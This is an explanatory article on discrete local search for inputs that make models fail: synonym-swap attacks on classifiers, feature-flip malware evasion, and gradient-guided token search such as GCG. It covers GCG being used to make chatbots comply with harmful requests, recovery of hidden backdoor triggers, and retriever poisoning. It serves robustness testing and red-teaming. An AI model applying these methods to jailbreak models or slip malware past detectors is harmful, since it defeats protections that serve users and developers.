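# Local search for inputs that make AI models fail, when the inputs are discrete

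## The search problem: discrete inputs, a loss, and small changes

Local search is a general optimisation method that starts from one candidate solution, examines others that differ from it by a small change, moves to a better one and repeats. People who test machine-learning models use it to look for failure inputs, which make a model do something its developer or tester considers wrong or harmful. Examples are a scathing film review that a classifier labels "positive", a malicious program that a malware detector passes as clean, and a question that leads a chatbot to give an answer its developer trained it to withhold.

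Such searches are comparatively easy with images, because every pixel can become slightly brighter or darker. Text, program code and lists of yes/no features cannot change gradually, so the search has to move in jumps. For example, there is no half-way version of replacing "good" with "fine", renaming a variable, or adding a request for camera access to a phone app.

### The formal problem

The problem has four parts: a model, a set $X$ of allowed inputs, a loss $L$ and a threshold $\tau$. The tester fixes the allowed inputs in advance, for instance as all texts that consist of one fixed question followed by 20 further words or word fragments. The loss gives every allowed input a number, and a low number should signal a failure. The task is then to

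$$\text{find } x \in X \text{ such that } L(x) \le \tau .$$

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) write the problem as a minimisation in *TROPT*, an open toolkit with 17 search methods under one interface. They look for the short string that gives the lowest total loss when inserted at a set place in one or more surrounding texts. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) use a threshold in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. Their search stops once it finds a good enough input or reaches a maximum number of rounds. The threshold version is more natural for most testing, since any failure is worth knowing about and testers don't need to find the worst input.

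The results depend heavily on the loss. Jones and colleagues wanted to find French prompts that a model continues in English, so they added a score for how French the prompt looks to a score for how English the continuation looks, and searched for a high total. The loss is this total with the sign reversed. On GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the search returned the prompt "faire affluent lieu versdu", which the model continued with "is of the poor". This failure is harmless, and a human tester would probably not have typed that prompt.

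A more common loss serves token forcing, the search for an input that makes a model likely to produce a chosen sequence. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, from the fixed vocabulary that a language model reads. *Claudini* (2026), a paper in which an AI agent designs new search algorithms, gives the standard form. For a target sequence $t_1, \dots, t_T$ the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

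where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token, given the full input and the target tokens so far. If the target has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91 or so. There is also a natural threshold. As Jones and colleagues point out, once the whole target has a probability of at least 0.5, a model that always picks its most likely next token is certain to produce it. That corresponds to a loss of about 0.69. In their experiments the target often appeared at much lower probabilities, so 0.69 is sufficient without being necessary.

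### Why a word is not a pixel

The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers that it looks up in a table with one row per token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of its Llama 3 language models, reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 16,384 in the largest. *DynaSpec* (2025) lists larger vocabularies for two other models, with 152,000 tokens for Qwen 2.5 and 262,000 for Gemma 3.

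All the arithmetic after the look-up is smooth, so we can compute gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. If raising one number by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.03, the slope for that number is −3. Backpropagation computes all the slopes together, using a few times the computation of a single run of the model.

For an image, the gradient almost directly gives a change that makes the model fail. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. A change of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, altered an image classifier's label for a photograph. They explained that many small changes add up to a large one. Suppose a classifier multiplies 150,000 pixel values by weights of average size 0.01 and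 sums the results. Shifting each value by 0.007 in the worst direction then moves the sum by 10.5, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Larger models have not eliminated the problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with an altered panda image that a network misclassifies but people can't distinguish from the original.

In their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) name two difficulties in searching for small changes to text that make a model fail. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and there is no gradient with respect to a discrete input. A tester can compute the gradient with respect to the embeddings instead, but a step along it usually ends at a point that is not the embedding of any token. The smallest Llama 3 model, for example, has 128,000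 token embeddings in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and nearly all of that space is empty.

A stored pixel is also discrete, since it takes one of 256 values, but those values are ordered and neighbouring ones look alike. Token numbers 5,001 and 5,002 have no such relation. Search over text is limited less by the lack of continuity than by the lack of small changes. It also has fewer values to adjust. An image has many thousands, whereas a short prompt has perhaps 20 positions, each of which can only change a lot or not at all. Two families of methods use gradients anyway. One uses them as hints about which token swaps to try, and the other lets the search pass through points that correspond to no token, then converts the result back to text.

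### Neighbourhoods, descent and local optima

The simplest exact method is to try every candidate, which is feasible when the candidates are single tokens. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied reward models, which score how much people would like an answer. They asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the reply. This meant about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Versions of "love", "wonder" and "hope" came near the top of one ranking. Because the search covers every token, failing to find one that scores above some level proves that none exists. For longer replies, the researchers had to switch to a guided search.

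The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of free positions, so trying them all quickly becomes infeasible. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, two free positions give about 16 billion inputs, and 20 give $128{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{102}$.

Local search examines only the current input's neighbourhood, which is the set of inputs that one permitted change can reach. If the permitted change is to replace one token in a 20-token input, each position can take 127,999 other values, so the input has about 2.56 million neighbours. A malware detector that reads 100 yes/no features has about $10^{30}$ possible inputs, but each input has only 100 neighbours if the permitted change is to flip one feature.

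Descent repeatedly moves to a neighbour with a lower loss and stops when there is none. The input where it stops is a local optimum, which may not be a good one. For example, suppose a toy classifier reads two-word reviews, with "good" or "fine" in the first place and "film" or "plot" in the second. The loss is 5 for "good film", 6 for "fine film", 7 for "good plot" and 1 for "fine plot". A descent that starts at "good film" and swaps one word at a time stops immediately, because both neighbours have a higher loss. If the search can swap both words together, "fine plot" becomes a neighbour and "good film" is no longer a local optimum. Whether an input is a local optimum therefore depends on the neighbourhood. Variable neighbourhood search uses this fact by changing the size of its jumps when it gets stuck.

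Larger neighbourhoods take more computation to search. Allowing two swaps in a 20-token input raises the number of neighbours from 2.56 million to about 3 trillion. Even the single-swap neighbourhood is usually too large to check in full. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the exact input to a language model from its output. One of the methods they compared was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to propose single-token swaps and then tests the proposals on the model. They gave GCG roughly 490,000 runs of the model per search. With the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in their main experiments, an input of ten tokens has about 502,000 single-swap neighbours, so a whole search could not have tested every neighbour of even one input. When a practical search over text stops improving, it has often only failed to find a better neighbour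 among those it sampled, and the input it stopped at may not be a local optimum.

Experiments show that a loss can guide search even in spaces this large. Skapars and colleagues measured how often guided search could recover one exact input. For two-token inputs, 100,000 random guesses would cover 0.004 per cent of the possibilities. Their method, which works on blends of tokens, found the exact input every time in fewer than 1,000 attempts on a model with 33 million parameters. The advantage shrinks as inputs get longer. At ten tokens, the method recovered 13.6 per cent of inputs on the same model and none on a model with 3 billion parameters, after up to 100,000 iterations. These percentages do not carry over to failure search, because recovering one particular input is harder than finding any one of the many that may trigger a failure, but the advantage of guided search probably shrinks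 with length there too.

### What the searcher can observe

A searcher with full access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A searcher with score access can send inputs and receive numbers, such as the probability of each label or of the next token. A searcher with answer-only access receives just the label or the text. Papers often use "white-box" for full access and "black-box" for the other two, so the term "black-box" doesn't show whether a method needs scores. Several of the black-box methods that Belinkov and Glass describe do need the prediction score.

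The access a tester needs depends on both the search method and the loss, which Ben-Tov and Sharif's toolkit keeps separate. Random search over token swaps uses no gradients, but if its loss is the token-forcing loss, the tester still needs the probabilities of the target tokens. If the tester sees only the model's answers, the obvious loss is 0 for a failure and 1 for anything else. Almost every neighbour then has the same loss as the current input, so comparing losses rarely shows which change to make. Testers can make the loss more graded by having a second model score the answers, or by running the search on a surrogate model that they can inspect.

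Skapars and colleagues measured how much scores help by varying the number their method could use for each output token, on inputs of up to three tokens and outputs of 25. With the output text alone, the method recovered 14.8 per cent of the inputs. Adding the score of the most likely token raised this to 43.8 per cent, the ten most likely to 90.8 per cent, and all 50,257 to 96.2 per cent. The method had the model's gradients throughout, so the experiment isolates the value of the scores but does not simulate an outsider, who would lack those gradients. The results still suggest that a service helps a searcher considerably by revealing even a few token probabilities, and Skapars and colleagues cite documentation from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that describes such a feature.

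Gradients may matter less than expected. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four open models under the same compute limit and ranked the methods by the loss they reached. GCG had a mean rank of about 4.5, compared with about 5 for a method that replaces the gradient with random numbers and so relies on scores alone.

### Altering an input, or searching for any input

The term "adversarial search" covers two different tasks. In one, the tester starts with a real input that the model handles correctly, such as a negative review, and looks for an altered version that keeps the meaning but changes the model's answer. In the other, the tester chooses a behaviour and looks for any input that triggers it, even gibberish.

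The allowed sets differ enormously in size. Suppose a review has 20 words, each with eight acceptable synonyms, and the tester permits at most three replacements. That leaves about 596,000 versions, few enough to run them all through a small classifier. A search over all 20-token inputs has the $10^{102}$ possibilities from before. Jones and colleagues note that their audits of language models also have a smaller target than the usual attacks on classifiers. An attack on a two-label classifier succeeds if the label changes, whereas an audit succeeds only if the language model produces one of a few particular outputs among a vast number.

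The two tasks also differ in what counts as success. If an altered review keeps its meaning, the correct label stays the same, so a changed label is an error. The difficulty is establishing that the meaning is the same. Belinkov and Glass describe studies that capped the number of edits, drew replacements from synonym lists or filtered them by similarity, all as substitutes for human judgement of whether the two texts mean the same thing. In a search for any input, nobody has to compare two texts, but someone has to decide whether the output is really a failure. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, argues that such problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older problem of small changes to images. The contrast between the two tasks supports at least the point about definition.

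### Who runs these searches

Testers can also find failure inputs in other ways. They can write prompts by hand, ask a language model to propose them, or train one to generate them. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe hand-written prompts as a strong baseline that is hard to scale, and note that a model proposing prompts is limited to text it would be likely to generate. Direct search over tokens doesn't have this limit, so its results often look like nonsense, but it can also find inputs that nobody would think of.

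This matters most for audits before release. Jones and colleagues consider behaviours that are rare in the training data but harmful if they occur, such as deleting a user's files. A hidden trigger is the extreme case. Skapars and colleagues ran their method on a model that competition organisers had trained to produce unwanted outputs in response to secret phrases. The method recovered six of the phrases, each in under 1,000 iterations. However, it used the scores for the unwanted outputs, so an auditor who does not know the hidden behaviour would have to guess it first.

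Testers also use search to check defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives two reasons for such checks: an adversary may attack the system, and resistance to worst-case inputs measures a kind of progress that average accuracy misses. In red-teaming, where testers play the attacker, the search is informative only if it is about as good as a real attacker's.

Real attackers can run the same search algorithm as researchers. Ben-Tov and Sharif informed the affected model providers before publishing their toolkit. They defend the release by arguing that a motivated attacker could rebuild the methods from published papers, while defenders need faithful versions to test against. This argument is plausible for methods already in print, but weaker for the new combinations that the toolkit makes easy. Ben-Tov and Sharif used one such combination to plant passages in the search results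 of a commercial OpenAI model that they could only query.

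## Descent by word swaps and feature flips against classifiers

The simplest way to alter an input is to replace words with synonyms until a text classifier changes its label. The loss is usually the probability of the correct label, so the tester needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients. Most of the careful comparisons date from 2018 to 2022 and use models that are small by current standards, mainly BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers fine-tune for tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones.

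### Candidate lists and greedy replacement

Before the search starts, the tester lists acceptable replacements for each word. In *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022) took up to 50 candidates per word, all the same part of speech as the original, from the dictionaries WordNet, which groups English words by meaning, and HowNet, which breaks words into basic units of meaning. Other researchers use a word's nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors. The search chooses at most one candidate for each word. Without the limit of three replacements, the earlier 20-word review with eight synonyms per word has $9^{20}$ versions, or about $10^{19}$.

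Greedy search scores every version that is one swap away from the current text, keeps the best and repeats. A query is one input sent to the model. In the 20-word review, the first round takes 160 queries. The second takes 152 because the usual rule lets each word change only once, and five rounds take 720 in total. Longer texts need more rounds and more queries per round, so the total grows roughly with the square of the length.

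Importance ranking is a version of this search that needs fewer queries. The tester deletes each word in turn, notes how far the probability of the correct label falls, and sorts the words by that drop. The search then replaces each word in that order with its best synonym until the label changes. Five swaps in the same review take 20 queries for the ranking and 40 for the synonyms. One swap is sometimes enough. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a classifier changed its label for a one-sentence film review when "harmless" replaced "good".

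Greedy methods often change more words than they need to, so Zhao and colleagues added a second stage that restores the original words one at a time, starting with the least important, and searches for new synonyms for those still changed. On film reviews averaging 225 words, their method changed 2.3 per cent of the words, compared with 5.1 to 8.7 per cent for three greedy methods.

The ranking can also lead the search to change the wrong words. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) give the example "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers". A ranked attack changed "not", "movie" and "hate", the three words with the highest importance scores, but the classifier's label stayed the same. Replacing "because", which had a score close to zero, with "as" changed the label. A greedy search that tried every position would have found that swap in its first round.

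### Insert, delete and exchange

Greedy search never revises a swap, even if later swaps have made it useless. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) fixes this with a local search that has three moves. In the paper's example, the original sentence is "I love this movie", where "love" can become "like" or "favor", and "movie" can become "film" or "picture". From "I like this movie", the search can insert another swap ("I like this film"), delete the existing one ("I love this movie"), or exchange it for another ("I favor this movie"). The formal definition of an exchange also allows restoring one word and swapping a different one in the same step. Each round tests all the available moves and makes the best one, and the search stops when the label changes or no move improves the loss.

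Liu and colleagues compared this search with the original search method in five earlier attacks, using each attack's own candidate lists. Two of the earlier methods keep a population of altered texts, 60 in these tests. One, a genetic algorithm, mixes words from the more successful texts and adds random changes. The other, particle-swarm search, moves each text towards its own best version so far and the best in the whole population. The table gives one comparison for each kind of method, with the average number of queries in brackets. IMDB and MR are collections of film reviews. SNLI contains sentence pairs, and the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one word at a time.

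| Method compared | Texts and classifier | Success of that method | Success of insert, delete and exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, every position | IMDB, BERT | 91.2% (3,967) | 94.2% (4,332) |
| Greedy, importance ranking | MR, BERT | 78.6% (128) | 92.9% (614) |
| Genetic algorithm | IMDB, LSTM | 94.6% (2,257) | 99.3% (665) |
| Particle swarm | SNLI, BERT | 76.4% (2,151) | 76.4% (233) |

The local search had the higher success rate in 25 of 26 combinations of task and classifier. It usually needed far fewer queries than the population methods but several times as many as importance ranking. The extra moves probably explain only a small part of the higher success rate. In the six combinations where Liu and colleagues also ran plain greedy search, the same algorithm with insertions alone, the delete and exchange moves added between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. Most of the advantage over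 importance ranking seems to come from rechecking every position in each round.

### When greedy search is justified

Finding the best set of swaps is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as texts get longer. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, looked for conditions under which greedy search nevertheless comes close. The condition they use is submodularity, which means that each further swap brings diminishing returns. Let $f(S)$ be the quantity the tester wants to raise, such as the probability of a wrong label after the set of swaps $S$. Then $f$ is submodular if, for every set $A$ contained in a larger set $B$ and every swap $e$ outside $B$,

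$$f(A \cup \{e\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{e\}) - f(B).$$

A swap must therefore help at least as much when made early as when made late. If $f$ also starts at zero or above and never decreases when the search is allowed to change more positions, greedy search that changes at most $m$ positions reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value.

Suppose the best $m$ swaps together would raise $f$ by some amount from its current value. Under diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least that amount, so at least one of them alone gives at least $1/m$ of it. Greedy search takes a swap at least that good, which leaves at most $1 - 1/m$ of the gap. After $m$ rounds, at most $(1 - 1/m)^m$ of the original gap remains, which is never more than $1/e$, or about 37 per cent.

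Few classifiers meet the condition. Lei and colleagues prove that it holds for a simplified convolutional network, which processes text in short windows. The network takes each filter's strongest response to any window and computes a weighted sum of these responses. The theorem assumes that the windows don't overlap, the output weights are not negative, and no permitted swap lowers any filter's response.

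Even these conditions look too weak when a window holds more than one word. Suppose a filter gives 5 for one window and 0 for another, and two possible swaps in the second window add 3 each. Either swap alone leaves the strongest response at 5, but both together raise it to 6. The second swap gains more than the first, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Single-word windows avoid this problem, but then the network can't respond to phrases.

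Their other theorem covers a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries information forward. The theorem assumes that the network carries forward only one number, that its weights are positive, and that its response levels off as its input grows. It does not apply to the recurrent network in their experiments, which had 512 units.

Liu and colleagues checked the condition directly on 300 texts, 100 for each of three classifiers, and found that it held for one text. In one violation they describe, a swap raised the probability of the wrong label about 1.6 times as much after another swap as it did alone, though both increases were only a few millionths. The test counts even violations this small, so greedy search may still work well on many texts, but the 63 per cent guarantee can't be relied on.

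The guarantee for insert, delete and exchange has the same weakness. If $S$ is a local optimum for the three moves, $C$ the best allowed set of swaps and $V$ the set of all candidate swaps, Liu and colleagues show that

$$2f(S) + f(V \setminus S) \;\ge\; f(C) + \text{a correction},$$

where $V \setminus S$ contains every candidate swap that the search did not choose, and $f$ is zero for any set that is not allowed. The correction measures how far $f$ is from submodular. When $f$ is submodular the correction is not negative, so either $S$ or the unchosen set reaches a third of the best value. The algorithm tests both where it can. If some word also has more than two candidates, the unchosen set would give that word two replacements at once and is not allowed, so its value is zero and $S$ itself reaches half of the best value.

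For other functions the correction can be negative, and calculating it requires trying every version of the text. Liu and colleagues did this for one short review. The bound was close to 0.5, and the search came near the true optimum. The calculation helps to explain why the search worked on that text, but a tester who can try every version doesn't need the search.

Reaching a fraction of the best value may also not be enough to make the classifier fail. If the best swaps give the wrong label a probability of 0.9 in a two-label classifier, swaps that achieve half that value give it 0.45, and the classifier still answers correctly.

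### Three swaps that only work together

In the two-word film reviews from before, swapping both words together was enough to leave the local optimum. In other texts, even pairs of swaps look worse than the original. Suppose a text has three replaceable words and the loss is the classifier's margin, its score for the correct label minus its score for the nearest rival, so that a margin of 0 or less is a failure. Each word has two synonyms, which the classifier treats alike. If $k$ is the number of swapped words, the margin is

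$$1 + 0.5k - 3.5 \cdot [\text{words 1, 2 and 3 are all swapped}],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

| Words swapped | Number of texts | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.0 |
| One | 6 | 1.5 |
| Two | 12 | 2.0 |
| All three | 8 | −1.0 |

Eight of the 27 texts are failures, but descent by single swaps finds none of them. All six neighbours of the original have a higher margin, so the original is a local optimum and the search stops there. Something like this could happen when three words carry the same cue and any one of them is enough to keep the label.

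The example violates submodularity. The three swaps together lower the margin by 2.0, so under diminishing returns at least one of them would have to lower it by about 0.67 or more alone, but each raises it by 0.5. Delete and exchange moves don't help because no swap has been chosen yet. The final test of the unchosen swaps would find the failure if each word had only one synonym, because the unchosen swaps would then be exactly the three needed. With two synonyms per word, that set is not allowed because it replaces each word with both of its synonyms.

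Some methods called "greedy" would find the failure in the three-word text. The version tested in *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) takes the best available swap even when it makes the loss worse, and continues until the label changes or the words run out, so it would reach the failure in three steps. It does much worse if the text has 20 replaceable words and only words 1, 2 and 3 have the joint effect. Every swap still carries a penalty of 0.5, so swapping all three produces a failure only if the search has swapped at most five words in total. The search chooses blindly until it has swapped two of the three, after which the third is clearly the best move. It must therefore swap two of the three within its first four swaps, which has about a 9 per cent chance of happening.

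Beam search keeps several versions in each round instead of one. In the 20-word text, a beam wide enough to hold all 760 two-swap versions would certainly find the triple. A beam of eight could easily discard the useful pairs, because all pairs have the same margin at that stage.

*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) gives a real case where an attack needs two edits. The systems it studies write a program from a few example inputs and outputs, and the search corrupts some of those examples. On tasks where no single corruption could succeed, exhaustive search found two-edit attacks but greedy search found none, because the first edit looked harmless until the second was made. Beam search with a width of 32 did as well as exhaustive search.

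Another remedy is to replace several words at once. Lei and colleagues use gradients to select up to five words, then try combinations of replacements for them. When they allowed changes to 20 per cent of the words in news articles, this method fooled a convolutional network in 45.4 per cent of cases, compared with 28.4 per cent for one-word greedy search. Interactions between words may not explain all of the gain, because Lei and colleagues note that their classifier's output was somewhat noisy, which could hide the effect of a single swap.

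### Does the search method matter?

Many papers that introduced a new search method also changed the candidate lists, so a higher success rate could come from looser rules about which words count as synonyms. Yoo and colleagues held the lists fixed and compared the methods on three collections of texts. Their results for BERT on short film reviews, with average queries per successful attack in brackets, show how much the lists matter.

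| Search method | Word-vector list | WordNet list | HowNet list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking by deletion | 17.0% (29) | 54.0% (40) | 53.6% (59) |
| Greedy, every position | 20.6% (35) | 59.4% (69) | 78.6% (214) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% (175) | 65.8% (303) | 81.2% (632) |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 65.4% (2,078) | 82.4% (2,039) |

Changing the list raised greedy search's success rate from 20.6 to 78.6 per cent, a larger difference than any change of method made with the list held fixed. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the choice of method has a modest effect. They recommend importance ranking for long texts or tight time limits, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise. They also suggest that the problem may be approximately submodular for models like BERT, which would explain why greedy search performs nearly as well as methods that use many more queries.

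Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) went further in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, arguing that these benchmarks hardly test search. They used the word-vector list, which accepts only replacements very similar to the original word. The average word has 0.72 candidate replacements, and words with at least one candidate have only 2.63 on average. One of their baselines picks words and replacements at random, keeps any swap that lowers the loss, and goes through the text repeatedly. On the short film reviews, it succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases with about 15 queries, slightly more often than importance ranking.

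When Berger and colleagues removed the similarity rules, the same random baseline reached a 98.7 per cent success rate with about 16 queries, while greedy search reached 100 per cent with over 1,100. But the random baseline changed 37.5 per cent of the words, compared with 9.2 per cent for greedy search. The researchers concluded that the rules were too strict for search to make a difference, and that without the rules the classifiers were too easy to break.

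Their criticism is convincing for the word-vector list but does not apply to the others. The HowNet list has a larger search space, and checking every position in each round gained 25 points over importance ranking. More elaborate methods added less to greedy search, at most about 6 points on these reviews. The gain was larger on longer restaurant and business reviews with the WordNet list, where particle swarm reached 74.9 per cent and greedy search 63.2 per cent, but particle swarm needed about 20 times as many queries.

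The averages do not show how common cases like the three-word example are. If only a coordinated set of swaps can make the classifier fail on a text, and every method misses it, the benchmark records a failed attack for each method and they all look equally good.

More recent papers examine query limits more closely. *LBA* (2026) reports results on short film reviews at three query budgets for TextFooler, an importance-ranking method, and TextBugger, a related method that can also edit single characters. TextBugger led at the smallest budget, with 42 per cent to TextFooler's 26. Both reached about 75 per cent at the middle budget, and TextFooler led at the largest, with 96 per cent to 78, so a comparison at any one budget would have been misleading. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares methods that use only the classifier's output labels. Its targets include a classifier built on Qwen 2.5, a much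 newer model than BERT. In one set of results, with a limit of 100 queries, three such methods succeeded on 44.9 to 50.6 per cent of short film reviews, so the differences between methods are again fairly small.

Saving queries can mean changing more of the text. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) presents new word-selection methods that need at most a quarter as many queries as two older greedy attacks but change two to four times as many words. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses beam search against misinformation classifiers, partly because greedy replacement can make unnecessary changes. These results fit the older finding that no single method has the highest success rate, the fewest queries and the fewest changed words.

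### Malware described by yes/no features

The same search works on feature lists. *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which teams altered malicious Windows programs to get past neural-network detectors. The organisers represented each program by 22,761 yes/no features, each recording whether it includes a particular system call. Teams could only change 0s to 1s, because adding an unused call should leave the malware working, whereas removing one might break it. The search therefore has only one option for each missing feature, which is to add it, rather than a list of synonyms to choose from.

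Single-flip descent is slow here because a full round tests up to 22,761 flips, and reaching a local optimum can take hundreds of rounds. The winning team therefore flipped several features at once, choosing those with the largest gradients. Their search starts with eight flips, doubles the number after an improvement and halves it after a failure. It stops when flipping only the feature with the largest gradient doesn't help. The stopping point may not be a local optimum, because the search hasn't tested the other single flips.

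The team also tried to escape these stopping points. In one test, they attacked a detector they had trained to resist an earlier feature-flipping attack. The detector missed 6.3 per cent of unaltered malware. The basic search raised this to 53.8 per cent, random jumps from the stopping point to 62.9 per cent, and restarts from feature lists that resembled harmless programs to 90.8 per cent. The basic search had missed many failures that its own moves could reach from a different starting point.

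Two other teams built detectors that no such search can defeat. They trained networks with no negative weights, so adding a feature can never make a program look less malicious. The unaltered program therefore already has the lowest loss in the allowed set, and no combination of additions can work. One of these detectors missed 5.4 per cent of malware both before and after each of three attacks that had full access to the network. The guarantee holds only if attackers are limited to adding features. The restriction on weights also lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, to 0.883 on unaltered files, compared with 0.913 for an ordinary network.

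## Token swaps guided by gradients

Greedy search can test every synonym swap in a short review, but a tester who wants any failure input from a language model can put any token in any position. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, testing every single-token swap in a 20-token input would take about 2.56 million runs of the model. Ben-Tov and Sharif's version of GCG took about an hour on one graphics card to run 500 steps on Gemma 3 12B, which has 12 billion parameters, testing up to 512 swaps at each step. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, so at that rate, one step that tested every swap in a 20-token input would take about 20 hours.

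A tester who has the model's weights can use the gradient to estimate the effect of every swap at once, then test only the most promising ones.

### HotFlip and AutoPrompt

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied this shortcut to classifiers that read text one character at a time. These classifiers represent each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for that character and a 0 for every other character in the alphabet. Changing "a" to "b" lowers the entry for "a" from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for "b" from 0 to 1, so the predicted change in the loss is the slope for "b" minus the slope for "a". One run of the model and one backpropagation give all the slopes. For a 200-character text and an alphabet of 70 symbols, testing every swap directly would take nearly 14,000 runs.

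HotFlip uses beam search to find several changes that work together. It adds up the predicted effects of the changes and recomputes the gradients after each one. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on a classifier that sorts news articles by topic, keeping ten versions in the beam and changing at most 10 per cent of the characters. For more than 90 per cent of the articles, the search made the classifier give a wrong label a probability of at least 0.9. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to "P" changed the label of an article about the centenary of Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech".

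The same method did much worse with whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar vectors and the same part of speech. They found one or two swaps that changed the classifier's label for just 2 per cent of the film reviews it had labelled correctly. The strict rules probably explain much of the low success rate, as they did in the benchmarks that Berger and colleagues criticised.

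*AutoPrompt* (2020) applied the idea to language models for a different purpose, finding prompts that make a model perform a classification task. The method adds a few free tokens to every example and searches for the tokens that make the correct answers most likely. It uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements for one position, then runs the model on the shortlisted replacements to see which works best. Drawing up the shortlist takes about as much compute as one run of the model and one backpropagation.

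### One step of GCG

Zou, Wang and colleagues extended AutoPrompt into GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) and used it to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. GCG has become a common choice for testing language models, and the procedure is the same for harmless targets. For example, Akar adapted it in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) to find suffixes that make a model answer in German.

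Suppose the tester asks a question in English, adds 20 free tokens after it, and wants the answer to begin "Die Antwort ist". The loss is the token-forcing loss for those words. Each step starts by running the model once on the question, the current free tokens and the target. Backpropagation then gives each free position $i$ a vector $g_i$, with one slope for each number in that token's embedding.

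The method next converts these slopes into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The embedding of a token is its one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table, so the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector has the entry

$$d_{i,v} = E_v \cdot g_i$$

for each token $v$, where $E_v$ is the embedding of $v$. If the current token at position $i$ is $a$, the predicted effect of swapping it for $v$ is

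$$L(\text{after}) - L(\text{before}) \;\approx\; d_{i,v} - d_{i,a} = (E_v - E_a)\cdot g_i .$$

This is the HotFlip formula with tokens in place of characters. One multiplication by the embedding table gives the scores for every candidate token at a position, so all 2.56 million predictions take very little time.

At each position, GCG shortlists the $k$ tokens with the lowest scores. Ben-Tov and Sharif give the original settings as $k = 256$ and 512 tests per step. With 20 positions, the shortlists hold 5,120 swaps. For each test, GCG picks a random position and then a random token from that position's shortlist. It runs the model on all 512 altered inputs, computes the true loss of each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The next step starts from that input with a new gradient.

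Practical versions also discard some swaps before testing them. The search chooses token IDs, but a user sends text, and the tokenizer may split that text into different tokens.

As published, GCG adopts the best of the tested swaps even if all of them raise the loss. This lets it leave a local optimum, but it may also move away from a good input, so the tester should store the best input found so far.

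The same step can search for one suffix that works on several questions. Zou and colleagues add up the questions' gradients to form the shortlists and their losses to choose the winner. The search starts with one question and adds another each time the suffix works on all the current ones.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in which positions it tests at each step. AutoPrompt tests replacements at only one position, so the step is wasted if none of them helps. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods on Vicuna, an open chatbot, with the same number of tests per step. GCG made the model produce the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases, and AutoPrompt did so in 25. Two methods that search through continuous inputs never succeeded.

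Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, found a similar effect in retrievers, models that convert questions and passages into vectors and return the passages that best match a question. They searched for a 30-token passage that a retriever would return for many unrelated questions, and compared 150 tests at one random position with five tests at each of the 30 positions. On one retriever, testing every position raised the success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, to 81 per cent on one set of questions and 66 per cent on another. After a failed step, this method also moves on to the next five tokens in each position's ranking, while the random search may pick the same position again and repeat the same tests. The comparison doesn't separate these two differences, so some of the gain may come from avoiding repeated tests.

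### Why the search tests its proposals

The predictions can be badly wrong because the formula assumes that the slope is constant between the two tokens. Suppose each embedding is a single number $e$, the vocabulary has three tokens at −1, 0 and 1, and the loss is $(e - 0.4)^2$. The slope is $2(e - 0.4)$, which changes from 1.2 at the token 1 to −2.8 at the token −1.

| Swap | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
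|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| From 1 to −1 | −2.4 | +1.6 |
| From −1 to 0 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
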